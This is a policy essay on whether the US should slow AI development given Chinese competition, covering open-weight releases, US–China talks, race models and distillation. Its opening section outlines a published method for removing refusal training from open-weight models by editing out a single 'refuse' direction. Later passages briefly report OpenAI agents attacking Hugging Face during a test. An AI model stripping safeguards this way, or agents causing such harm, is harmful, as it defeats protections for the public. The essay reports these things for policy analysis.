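Because Claude runs on computers that Anthropic or a partner controls, Anthropic can filter requests, close the accounts of customers who misuse the model, or withdraw it. A developer that publishes a model's weights doesn't have to pay for filtering on other people's machines, but it can't require that filtering either. People who download DeepSeek's R1, for example, get the model without DeepSeek's filter.

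People who download an open-weight model get its training to refuse dangerous requests, but they can remove that training. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues showed how in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They gave each model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, recorded the numbers inside the model as it read them, and calculated the average difference between the two sets. This difference acts as a signal to refuse. When they altered the weights so that the model could no longer produce the signal, it answered harmful requests and lost little ability elsewhere. The method worked on 13 open-weight models, including Alibaba's Qwen. It needs no new training, so a skilled amateur can use it at very little cost.

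A developer also cannot recall released weights to correct a mistake. Graylin says that people have made about 200,000 variants of Qwen, and they would all remain in circulation even if Alibaba published a safer version. Careful testing before release therefore matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model is one safeguard that still works fairly well after the model is published. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed texts about biological threats from the training data of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing power needed for training, which even a poor start-up could afford. The model still resisted the researchers' attempts to teach it the missing material after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word).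 But the model was small, and it could still use dangerous information included in a question. The method also does little to prevent hacking, because repairing insecure software takes much the same knowledge as attacking it.

Open release isn't a fixed national policy. Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba keep some of their models closed. Graylin claims that Chinese officials reprimanded DeepSeek's founder for publishing such a good model, then changed their minds when the world admired it. If that is true, Beijing might also restrict open release if a Chinese model caused a disaster or officials decided a model was too useful to give away.

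### What Beijing has said and signed

China has signed several statements about the dangers of AI. In November 2023 it joined the United States and more than two dozen other governments in the Bletchley Declaration, which said that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. In February 2025 it signed the Paris summit declaration, which the United States refused to sign. Neither document requires developers to do anything.

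Direct talks between Washington and Beijing began in Geneva in 2024, where the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to four participants quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). That November the two governments nevertheless agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Donald Trump's administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals. At a summit in Beijing that May, the two countries agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

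In September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that the US and China notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (The Business Times, *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*). Later that week Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for these notifications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But they did not sign a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*).

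In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo explains that before an incident channel can work, each government must make its own companies report serious incidents, because it can't warn the other about an incident it doesn't know of. The two governments must then agree on how serious an incident has to be to justify a call. Triolo thinks an agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely reason to call. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face attack would probably meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's.

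The reporting duty could give Chinese developers a safety cost unrelated to censorship, though it has not done so yet. In a November speech, Bessent still described the channel as something the two countries were establishing, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. He also expected them to exchange good methods for testing advanced models before release.

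The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed always to involve people in major military decisions (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Neither government has explained how this would work or how compliance would be checked, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least minimal guardrails but had not defined them, according to HuffPost Greece. They plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

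### Chinese reactions to the slowdown debate

Beijing was interested in talks but not in Amodei's call for pacing. Two days after he published it, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The Chinese experts Qi interviewed for the Global Times were blunter. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said American companies wanted everyone else to slow down because Chinese models were improving so quickly. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the safety argument a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming advantage.

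Ma also predicted that "no company will actually slow down". He was at least partly wrong, because OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models that same month and Anthropic later delayed its next main training run. His suspicion of American motives is easier to understand, because Amodei asked for tighter controls on chips for China in the same essay. However, a state-run paper's choice of experts is weak evidence of what Chinese AI researchers think.

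Some Americans hope that US restraint would strengthen people in China who want more safety. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) argue that Chinese leaders would have "more breathing room" for precautions if Washington assured them that it would not use AI to undermine their rule. If they saw American AI as a threat to the Communist Party's survival, they might cut corners on safety to catch up. This is plausible, but it supports reassuring China about American intentions rather than slowing down. Even if an American company delayed a model by six months, Chinese leaders could still fear what it planned to do afterwards.

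The diplomatic record doesn't offer much support for the hope either. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's former national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals for limits as "a trap". The 2026 talks followed Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos, which supporters might cite as evidence that restraint helped. But officials seem to have reacted to what the model could do, and fear of it could explain Beijing's willingness to talk even if the restraint made no difference.

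China had other reasons to cooperate in November. The US Commerce Department had tightened chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and an economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* thought Beijing's priority was to stop further export controls. Xi's warmth towards Trump is therefore poor evidence that the autumn's pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic had impressed Beijing. China's own AI rules date from 2023, long before those pauses, so its regulators did not need an American example to start.

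This doesn't prove that American restraint has no effect, since the pauses are only a few months old and Amodei's demand for export controls gave Chinese officials an easy reason to dismiss the rest. Better evidence would be a Chinese company delaying a model, or a regulator requiring a new test, and citing an American precedent as a reason. There is already some evidence that safety methods spread. The Shanghai laboratory's framework, with its warning levels and limits for particular dangers, closely resembles the ones that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published earlier. American companies may influence Chinese safety work more by publishing methods that others can copy cheaply than by slowing down in the hope that others follow.

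## The argument against unilateral restraint

American restraint could leave Chinese developers no more careful than before and a few months closer to the frontier. Opponents of unilateral restraint expect this to happen, and their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Restraint would slow American developers noticeably.
2. Chinese developers would not slow down as much.
3. So the American lead would shrink or disappear.
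4. Losing the lead would be worse than the dangers that restraint removes.
5. So the United States should not restrain its developers unless China restrains its own.

The argument is stronger against some safety measures than others. Tests that cost a fraction of a percent as much as a training run would hardly slow anyone down, so someone could reject pacing for these reasons and still support compulsory testing. The claim about Chinese developers depends on how much they gain by following American ones, and according to ChinaTalk, a slowdown would reduce the United States' lead by less than many people assume. The claim that losing the lead would be worse than the dangers of going fast is the hardest to test.

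### What opponents say

Politicians and investors usually assert that last claim without much argument. Transformer quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who thinks the real threat to AI safety is another country getting to "set the global standard". Trump ("whoever wins AI wins"), Sacks ("every month counts") and Speaker Johnson, in his warning about a moratorium, make much the same point. Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

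*The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), quotes further examples to criticise them. Senator Ted Cruz said in May 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to "saddle AI developers with European style regulations". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth came closest to comparing the two dangers directly when he said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", though he was talking about putting AI into military systems, not training new models.

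These people don't all mean the same thing by winning. Sacks has said that the United States wins if "the world runs on the American technology stack", which describes a lead in adoption. Delaying training by a few months would do little damage to that lead, but higher prices or long release delays might do more. Andreessen's "global dominance" sounds more like military and political power, which could depend heavily on a lead in capability.

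Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, disputes the premise that safety rules slow developers down. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and he credits environmental standards with creating the electric car makers Tesla and BYD. This is probably too strong, since a research review he cites found only that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner inventions. Small effects would be reassuring enough for compulsory testing, but that reassurance doesn't extend to pacing rules, which work only if they slow training down.

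### Amodei's version

Dario Amodei accepts much of this argument but still wants to slow down. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports his view that the size of the American lead limits how far democratic countries can slow their own development. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he does not want any slowdown to let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. In effect, he thinks American companies can use part of their lead for safety. He also wants to extend that lead through tighter chip controls, better protection against the theft of models, and action against distillation.

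*Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that people who want a country to race have two priorities: avoiding anything that slows their own developers, and slowing their competitors. Amodei rejects the first, within limits, and agrees with the second.

Amodei wrote in September that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, but most estimates put the American lead at only about seven months, or nine if one counts from when developers finish their models. If Chinese developers kept their current pace, a one-year delay would leave the Americans three to five months behind. His plan to slow down therefore works only if chip controls lengthen the lead, if slower American progress also slows Chinese developers, or if China agrees to slow down too.

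In his November essay, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, so he doesn't think a Chinese lead is the worst danger. His opposition to a pause depends on his belief that careful developers can make the risk very small.

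### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, who study catastrophic risks, worked out how competition affects safety in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises their model. Each developer has a capability, *c*, which represents how quickly it could build transformative AI without any precautions. It chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its final score is

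score = c − s.

The developer with the highest score wins the race. The winner's level of safety is also the probability of avoiding a disaster, and a disaster leaves every developer with nothing.

Suppose an American developer has a capability of 0.9 and a Chinese developer has 0.6, and each developer's score is its capability minus its level of safety. If the Chinese developer takes no precautions, it scores 0.6. The American developer can then win with any safety level below 0.3, but at 0.4 it would score only 0.5 and lose. It therefore chooses a level just below 0.3, which leaves a risk of disaster of about 70%. If its lead in capability were only 0.1, the risk would be about 90%.

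In this example, each developer thinks a safe victory by the other is as bad as a disaster. The original model also allows for milder rivalry. If each developer instead thinks a safe victory by its rival is worth half as much as its own, the American developer can raise its safety to 0.6, which reduces its score to 0.3. The Chinese developer could still win by keeping its own safety just under 0.3, but this would give it only a 30% chance of the full prize. Letting the American developer win would give it a 60% chance of half the prize, which is worth the same, so it gains nothing by lowering its safety to win.

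In general, when the developers know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses

safety = margin / hostility,

up to a maximum of 1. Hostility is 1 for bitter enemies and 0.5 in the milder case.

| American margin | Risk of disaster between bitter enemies | Risk of disaster between milder rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |

These percentages are only illustrative, because nobody knows how much a month of delay would improve safety. But the model does show why both sides care about the lead. People who want American companies to bear more of the cost of safety can point out that the leader has the most room to be careful. Their opponents can answer that this is a good reason to protect the lead. In this model, however, a narrow victory is worth as much as an easy one, so a developer does best to use its whole lead for safety.

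In the model, the danger also grows as developers learn more about each other's capabilities, because a leader that knows its rival is close behind will take fewer precautions. Public rankings of AI models provide this kind of information. Embedded evaluators would mostly report on whether a company is taking the precautions it promised, which the model doesn't cover.

The model leaves out several things that matter in the real dispute:

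- There is a single finish line, and the loser's system can't cause a disaster. In reality a dangerous open-weight model could do harm even if its developer was in second place.
- A developer's capability doesn't depend on its rivals. Chinese developers who learn from American models might slow down when the Americans do.
- Every bit of safety costs the same amount of speed. Real developers can buy some safety, such as tests, with money and hardly any delay.
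- The developers choose once and can't make agreements or respond to each other later.

Later models change some of these assumptions. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers work toward a goal over a series of rounds, and in each round the careful ones pay a cost and progress more slowly than the careless ones. The result can depend on how far away the goal is. Only the developer that ignores safety bears the risk, which gives it a selfish reason to be careful. That reason is weaker for AI developers when outsiders share the damage.

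*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a bleaker model, in which developers race however bad the disaster would be. If a developer expects its rival to go ahead anyway, it expects to suffer from the disaster whether or not it waits, so the size of the disaster gives it no reason to wait. This reasoning is much less convincing if waiting would make the disaster less likely, for example because the leader uses the time to find safety methods that its rival can copy.

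### The safety tax

Researchers use the term *safety tax* for the performance or money that a developer gives up to make its system safer. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that buy computing power and divide their spending between performance and safety. It calculates how subsidies and changes in the price of computing power would affect the risk of disaster.

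A large enough subsidy to a single developer could make a disaster as unlikely as desired. This fits the earlier result that a developer far ahead of the others can be careful without losing its lead. But a smaller subsidy to a developer only somewhat more careful than its rivals often made a disaster more likely, presumably because the developer spent part of the money on going faster and its rivals responded. Raising the price of computing power for a group of similar developers improved safety only if extra spending increased performance faster than it increased safety.

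These results give some support to Amodei's plan to increase the American lead before using it for safety. They also suggest that it isn't enough for American companies to be slightly more careful than Chinese ones. If export controls gave American companies a bigger advantage and they used it to train more capable models sooner, the controls might not improve safety at all. The theory can't determine how large the advantage has to be in practice, because that depends on how much safety improves for each dollar developers spend on it.

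### One company or a whole country

The closest rivals of a US company that holds back a model on its own are American, though people often cite Chinese competition as a reason not to hold back. Rodriguez (2026), of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that every week a company waits gives its rivals a chance to attract its customers, investors and researchers.

A simplified example shows the difference between restraint by one company and restraint by one country. Suppose American company A is two months ahead of American company B and seven months ahead of the best Chinese developer. The table shows what happens if some of them wait three months while the others carry on at their usual speed.

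| Who waits three months | Company A compared with company B | Best American company compared with China |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 months ahead | 7 months ahead |
| Company A only | 1 month behind | 5 months ahead |
| Both American companies | 2 months ahead | 4 months ahead |
| Everyone, including China | 2 months ahead | 7 months ahead |

If company A waits alone, it loses first place, but the country loses only two months of its lead over China. The loss would be no greater if company A waited a year, because company B would still be five months ahead of China. A delay at Anthropic, which critics call a gift to China, would therefore shorten the American lead by at most Anthropic's margin over the next American company.

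The safety benefit is also smaller when only one company waits, because company B still releases its model on schedule. Company A can make its own model safer and publish what it learns, but it can't stop company B from releasing something dangerous. A rule for all American companies would remove more of the danger and protect company A's position in the US market. But it would shorten the country's lead over China by three months instead of two, so the argument about China is stronger against such a rule than against one company's restraint.

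American companies can't easily arrange such a slowdown among themselves, because agreements between competitors to limit what they produce can break antitrust law. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need government support.

If AI systems take over most AI research, a company that pauses may fall much further behind its rivals. Rodriguez says OpenAI's agents already do about three days of work for every day that its human researchers work. A rival whose research ran at four times today's speed would make four months of progress, at today's pace, during a one-month pause. This would make it harder for one company to hold back voluntarily. It would also make a national slowdown riskier if Chinese developers automated their research too, though their shortage of chips would limit how many automated researchers they could run.

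### How bad would losing be?

In his reply to Scott Alexander on Strange Loop Canon, Rohit Krishnan argues that the downside of restraint depends on which future one expects. He lists five uncertainties: how fast AI takes off, how difficult alignment is, how many developers have advanced AI, how much regulation slows them down, and how soon China catches up. If each has four levels, there are 1,024 combinations. Krishnan asked Claude to assign probabilities to them but doesn't claim the results were accurate.

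His simpler decision tree is more useful. It starts with recursive self-improvement.

| Does AI rapidly improve itself? | What else is true | What safety rules might cost |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | China is close behind | Everything, if the rules slow Americans down a lot; hardly anything if they don't |
| Yes | The American lead is secure | Little, and even a six-month delay might be fine |
| No | The best models decide who wins | Almost nothing if the American advantage in compute lasts, but a little if China can catch up |
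| No | The best applications decide who wins | A lot if the rules burden the businesses that use AI, but little if they affect only the models |

Krishnan says that in a world of ordinary AI, "losing means we're Europe", which he doesn't consider so terrible. If AI becomes almost godlike, he thinks "losing is forever". He doesn't put much weight on rapid self-improvement without human involvement, so he himself objects mainly to badly designed safety rules.

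In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Alexander had already challenged people who worry about the race by arguing that winning matters most in the scenario where safety also matters most. He points out that nobody "won" electricity, cars or computers in a way that let them rule the world. Nuclear weapons were different because one country briefly had them while its enemies had nothing similar. Alexander thinks AI would be like that only in a *fast takeoff*, in which a system improves itself so quickly that a country six months behind has no time to respond. But such a system would also be extremely hard to control, because its developers couldn't test each version before the next one arrived.

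This is a serious problem for anyone who treats AI as an ordinary technology when discussing its dangers and as a decisive weapon when discussing China. It's less of a problem for Amodei, who takes both dangers seriously. But his position requires a future between Alexander's two cases, in which AI progresses fast enough for a lead to matter but slowly enough for developers to keep control. Alexander doesn't rule out that even an ordinary lead might "tip the balance of a badly timed war". An AI that was much better at hacking could do this.

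A commenter on Krishnan's essay doubts that the first country to achieve recursive self-improvement would keep its lead, since a rival whose systems improved faster could overtake it. It could, but that might take a long time. Suppose American systems double in capability every month and Chinese systems start doing the same seven months later. The Chinese systems would stay seven months behind, which would make them 2⁷ = 128 times less capable. If they improved 10% faster than the American systems, they would catch up 77 months after the Americans started, and if they improved 50% faster, 21 months after. The leader could do a great deal in that time, including buying up most of the chips.

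Arbel and Tokson accept that exponential growth of this kind could create a lasting lead, but they don't expect such growth. They point out that technological progress usually has diminishing returns, and that even a very clever AI would need more chips, factories and electricity. Without exponential growth, they argue, there is no point at which someone wins the AI race for good. Knowledge also spreads too quickly for anyone to stay far ahead. OpenAI revealed little about how it built o1, its first reasoning model, but DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, only four months after o1 came out.

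They acknowledge that some leads do last. Western countries have stayed ahead for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that make advanced chips, because these depend on factories and practical experience that rivals can't easily copy. The American lead in compute looks more like these examples than the short-lived lead in models does. This suggests that slower training would put the lead in models at risk but leave the lead in compute mostly intact, as long as American companies kept buying chips and building data centres.

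Arbel and Tokson argue that either side could win lastingly only by using a temporary advantage to conquer or disable the other. They doubt that even very advanced AI could do this to a nuclear power, since many of China's nuclear systems are not on networks an attacker could reach. American nuclear weapons would presumably make it difficult for China to do the same to the United States. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) also asks how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination, and calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". But he agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues.

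The best reply is that losing to an authoritarian state might be irreversible. A government with far better AI than anyone else might be able to watch all its critics, defeat other countries' armies, and rely on fewer people who could refuse its orders. Democracies have recovered from many mistakes but might not recover from this, which is a good reason to take even a small chance of it seriously. In his essay on races, Alexander suggests that Xi Jinping would probably let everyone share in the benefits of a technological singularity, but few people would want to rely on that.

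Human extinction would be irreversible too, so this reply doesn't settle which risk is worse. If permanent authoritarian rule would be half as bad as extinction, a slowdown that reduced the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worthwhile if it raised the risk of such rule by less than two points. Officials who say America must win no matter what rarely make this kind of comparison, and anyone who tried would have to guess most of the numbers.

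The two risks are also hard to compare because a Chinese lead could affect both. Chinese developers have done worse than the leading American ones in most published safety tests, so AI might be more likely to escape human control if they led. But Bauschard questions the assumption that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make every other kind of national strength irrelevant. If an American company lost control of such a system, being ahead of China would not help the United States.

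### Stopping together

The argument against unilateral restraint doesn't apply if China slows down as well. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, used a mathematical model to study when self-interest alone might lead countries to agree to a moratorium on superintelligence. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, the result depends on four things: the gap between the two countries, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control, and the chance that the prize doesn't exist. The model has four possible outcomes:

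- In *Safe Harmony*, both countries pause.
- In *Preemption*, both race.
- In *Trust*, both would prefer to pause, but each fears that the other will cheat.
- In *Subversion*, the leader pauses and the country behind tries to overtake it.

The New Indian Express argues that Amodei's plan assumes Subversion and tries to solve the problem with export controls. In the model, the country behind stops trying to overtake when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. This is a fair criticism of a plan that is far more about chips than about sharing evidence of danger with Beijing. But even if China kept racing, export controls could still help by making it too slow to overtake. The newspaper also points out that statements like Trump's "whoever wins AI wins" make an agreement less likely, because they imply that the winner's advantage is enormous.

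In autumn 2026, three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed in *Mint* a way for countries to pause frontier AI development together. They want to halt production of chips that can train frontier models. Factories would instead make chips that can only run models approved by regulators, in some cases with the model built permanently into the chip. Countries would gradually retire their existing training chips. People could still use AI, but developers could not train more powerful models. The professors think such a *hardwired pause* could last a decade or more.

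The plan relies on the fact that few companies can make advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, each of which fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and ASML depends on a single German company for mirrors. Training a model well beyond today's best would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. A cheat would have to disguise the training the whole time as something else, such as answering customers' questions.

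The professors acknowledge several problems. Countries already have many training chips, so inspectors would first need to count them. Better algorithms would gradually make it easier to train a powerful model in secret with fewer chips. The companies that owned the approved models could become very profitable monopolies. Building a model permanently into a chip also creates a safety problem, because nobody could correct a flaw found later.

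Under the plan, the United States would give up its advantage in training, and China would give up the chance to catch up. If China also had fewer chips for running models, it might see the agreement as a way to make American superiority permanent. But China has some leverage over the supply chain because it refines most of the world's rare earths, and the professors' proposals include controls on these.

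The professors explain why countries might keep the agreement by treating it as a *repeated game*, in which a country that cheats gains an advantage now but loses the benefits of cooperation later, when the others respond. This gives countries a good reason to comply if inspectors can catch cheating within a few months. The incentive is weaker if cheating takes years to discover, and it may disappear in a fast takeoff, because a country that gained a decisive advantage by cheating once would have no reason to fear retaliation.

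Amodei prefers milder agreements with China, at least at first. The New Indian Express describes his four levels, which range from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons to a full pause. The third is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, for which he cites the American and Soviet agreements in the 1970s to limit nuclear missiles. The newspaper objects that, although satellites could count missile launchers, nothing can measure how fast an AI is improving itself. From the outside, a data centre that is training its own successor looks the same as one that is answering users' questions. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 did not ban underground nuclear tests, because other countries couldn't reliably detect them from a distance.

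Governments can't yet verify a modest limit on the speed of AI progress. Embedded evaluators could measure progress from inside a company, but both governments would have to trust the evaluators in the other country. Governments might be able to verify a ban on training chips, because chips are easier to count, but they are unlikely to accept one because it would be a much greater sacrifice.

Better verification could make the modest limit more realistic. The Institute for Progress (IFP) assessed the July letter on pacing, which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had signed by then. IFP recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on technical methods of verification. This work would be useful even to people who oppose slowing down now, because the methods would take time to develop and neither country would have to give up any of its lead.

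The way Americans talk about China may also affect the chances of an agreement. In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci doubts that Beijing will negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger". He cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat. The study didn't look at political leaders, and China and the United States have signed agreements on AI despite years of harsh language. But a leader who has told voters that losing to China would be catastrophic will find it harder to persuade them to accept an agreement that leaves neither country ahead.

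## Whether Chinese developers would catch up if American companies slowed down

Chinese developers progress partly by learning from American companies' models, methods and data. If American companies released new models more slowly, Chinese developers would have less to learn from and would probably slow down too, though opponents of unilateral restraint usually assume they would keep the same speed. How much they would slow down depends on how much of their progress is their own.

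### What a follower gains

American companies spend much of their computing power on reinforcement learning, in which a model repeatedly attempts hard tasks and learns from what works. This is slow and expensive, and a follower can skip much of it through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's output. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after DeepSeek trained it on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's own strongest model.

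Chinese companies have collected far more material than that from American models. Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that Anthropic had found DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax using over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* that Anthropic had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected distillation by September.

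A follower also saves money by waiting. Developers buy *training environments*, simulated tasks in which a model can practise, and the sellers charge most for the newest. ChinaTalk gives the example of two identical companies, one of which waits a few months, buys the same environments for a tenth of the price, and can spend the savings elsewhere.

Knowing that something is possible also helps developers catch up. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, since other developers put more effort into an idea once somebody has made it work. According to a source in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT.

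Finally, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, lists espionage alongside distillation and access to American chips as the ways China makes up for its shortage of compute. Someone who steals a model's parameters gets the whole model, and can get it before its public release.

All of this, except theft of unreleased work, becomes less useful as the follower gets closer to the leader. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese report cited by AI Under Heaven, he thinks that copying Claude can at best keep closing the gap and will hardly ever lead to overtaking. mtslive's *America First* similarly argues that if Chinese developers depend on American models for their progress, they won't necessarily take the lead when those models improve more slowly. To overtake, they would need to make progress of their own, which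 requires chips.

### Putting the gain into months

The most widely cited estimate comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), the think tank behind the 16 to 1 compute ratio. Its calculation has three steps:

1. The leading American companies have 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which is four doublings (2 × 2 × 2 × 2).
2. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, this should give a lead of about 13 months, or 3.25 months per doubling.
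3. Distillation helps Chinese developers about as much as having four times as many chips. That is two doublings, or 6.5 months, which leaves a lead of 6.5 months.

The result is close to the lag that Epoch AI observed. But this match is weak evidence, because a compute ratio of 3.5 to 1 would explain a similar lag without any distillation, as shown earlier.

The fourfold figure for distillation is the least certain part of the estimate. According to ChinaTalk, IFP based it on scarce evidence, including DeepSeek's distillation experiments with R1. In such experiments, a company trains a small model on the output of its own much stronger model, whose reasoning it can see in full. Moonshot, by contrast, is trying to build a very large model from the answers of a competitor that hides its model's reasoning. The gain could be much smaller in that case, or larger if the follower mainly wants one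 skill, such as programming.

Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation, Hindustan Times reports. IFP's estimate agrees, but the two may rest on much the same evidence. ChinaTalk suspects that Chinese developers gain somewhat more than 6.5 months in total from following American companies, because distillation is only part of that gain, and estimates that they would lag by 13 to 14 months if they didn't follow at all.

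Others think this is greatly overstated. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that data from frontier models gives a new model a very good start in reasoning, but denies that it is the main source of Chinese progress or that losing it would slow Chinese developers much. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* looked at what the three accused companies had used Claude for and called the impact "very mixed". Much distillation is routine work that many other models could do, such as cleaning up existing data. But Interconnects grants that distilling a particular skill can produce a large improvement, and that nobody knows how much use Anthropic failed to detect.

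Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, whose author visited most of the leading Chinese developers, objects to Americans blaming a whole country for what three companies did. That was a fair objection to Anthropic's February report, but by September Alibaba, Zhipu and Xiaomi had also been accused. A gain of about six months is plausible, but the evidence doesn't rule out two or three months.

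### If American companies halved their research compute

A law could slow American companies by limiting the compute they spend on research. If they cut it in half and Chinese developers changed nothing, the ratio would fall from 16 to 8. On IFP's figures, that is the loss of one doubling:

13 − 3.25 = 9.75 months.

The Americans would keep some of this lead despite distillation, but how much depends on how distillation works. If it always shortens the lead by 6.5 months, they would be left with 3.25 months, half of today's lead. If it instead closes half of any gap, they would be left with almost five months, about three quarters of today's lead. ChinaTalk similarly concludes that limits on compute or on the use of AI to do AI research would eliminate a good part of the American lead but probably not all of it.

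The loss happens only once, as long as American research compute then keeps growing as fast as Chinese compute. A fixed cap on research compute would be much more dangerous. If American companies could never use more than they use today and Chinese compute doubled every year, the lead would shrink by another 3.25 months each year.

Deeper cuts also make the disagreement about compute ratios more important. The plan by Larsen and Dean described earlier would cut a company's compute for capability research by 70%. If the American company starts with 16 times as much research compute as its Chinese counterpart, the cut leaves it with almost 5 times as much and a lead from compute of about seven months, before accounting for distillation. If it starts with Parrack's ratio of 3.5 to 1, the cut leaves the two companies about equal in research compute.

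### If they held finished models back

Delaying a release by six months differs from slowing development, because the American company keeps developing and can even use the unreleased model to help build the next one. Chinese developers have to learn from older models in the meantime. ChinaTalk supposes that following American companies saves them about six months, in which case the delay could set them back by about that much.

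The table shows what would happen if American companies waited six months longer than they do now to release each finished model. It uses the earlier estimates that Chinese models are seven months behind released American models and nine months behind finished ones.

| Effect on Chinese developers | Lag behind released American models | Lag behind finished American models |
|---|---|---|
| No delay (today) | 7 months | 9 months |
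| American delay doesn't affect them | 1 month | 9 months |
| Their models arrive 3 months later | 4 months | 12 months |
| Their models arrive 6 months later | 7 months | 15 months |

On IFP's figures, Chinese developers could lose at most about six months, since a follower can't lose more than it gains by following. The true result is probably somewhere in the middle, but in every row the American lead in finished models is at least as long as it is today. ChinaTalk therefore concludes that release delays would probably preserve the real gap and might widen it.

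The commercial risk is in the second row. If Chinese developers don't depend much on new American models, customers would soon be able to choose a Chinese model nearly as good as the best American model on sale. American companies would lose sales, and could eventually buy fewer chips and do less research. ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose revenue but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese competitors. Some customers would presumably keep using the Claude or ChatGPT model they already have.

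A release delay would also make theft more attractive, because stealing an unreleased model would be the quickest way to learn from it. A delay also deals mainly with misuse by the public. It would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face, because they did so during a test.

### Parrack's case that pacing is affordable

Parrack, whose compute estimates appeared earlier, assumes that pacing is good for safety and asks only whether the United States could do it without letting Chinese developers catch up. Parrack thinks it could by capping research compute while companies continue to sell AI, because the country would keep its large advantage in compute.

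Part of the argument is that pacing might delay a company less than it appears to. In 2026 OpenAI lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and had to notify more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. A company that worked more carefully might avoid some of these setbacks. That seems right, but avoiding setbacks of a few weeks wouldn't make up for halving a research budget. A seven-month lead is worth little if a rival can steal the model, and Parrack also wants to use the extra time to protect models from theft. Parrack cites a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, which found that frontier companies were not on track to keep out a state's spies.

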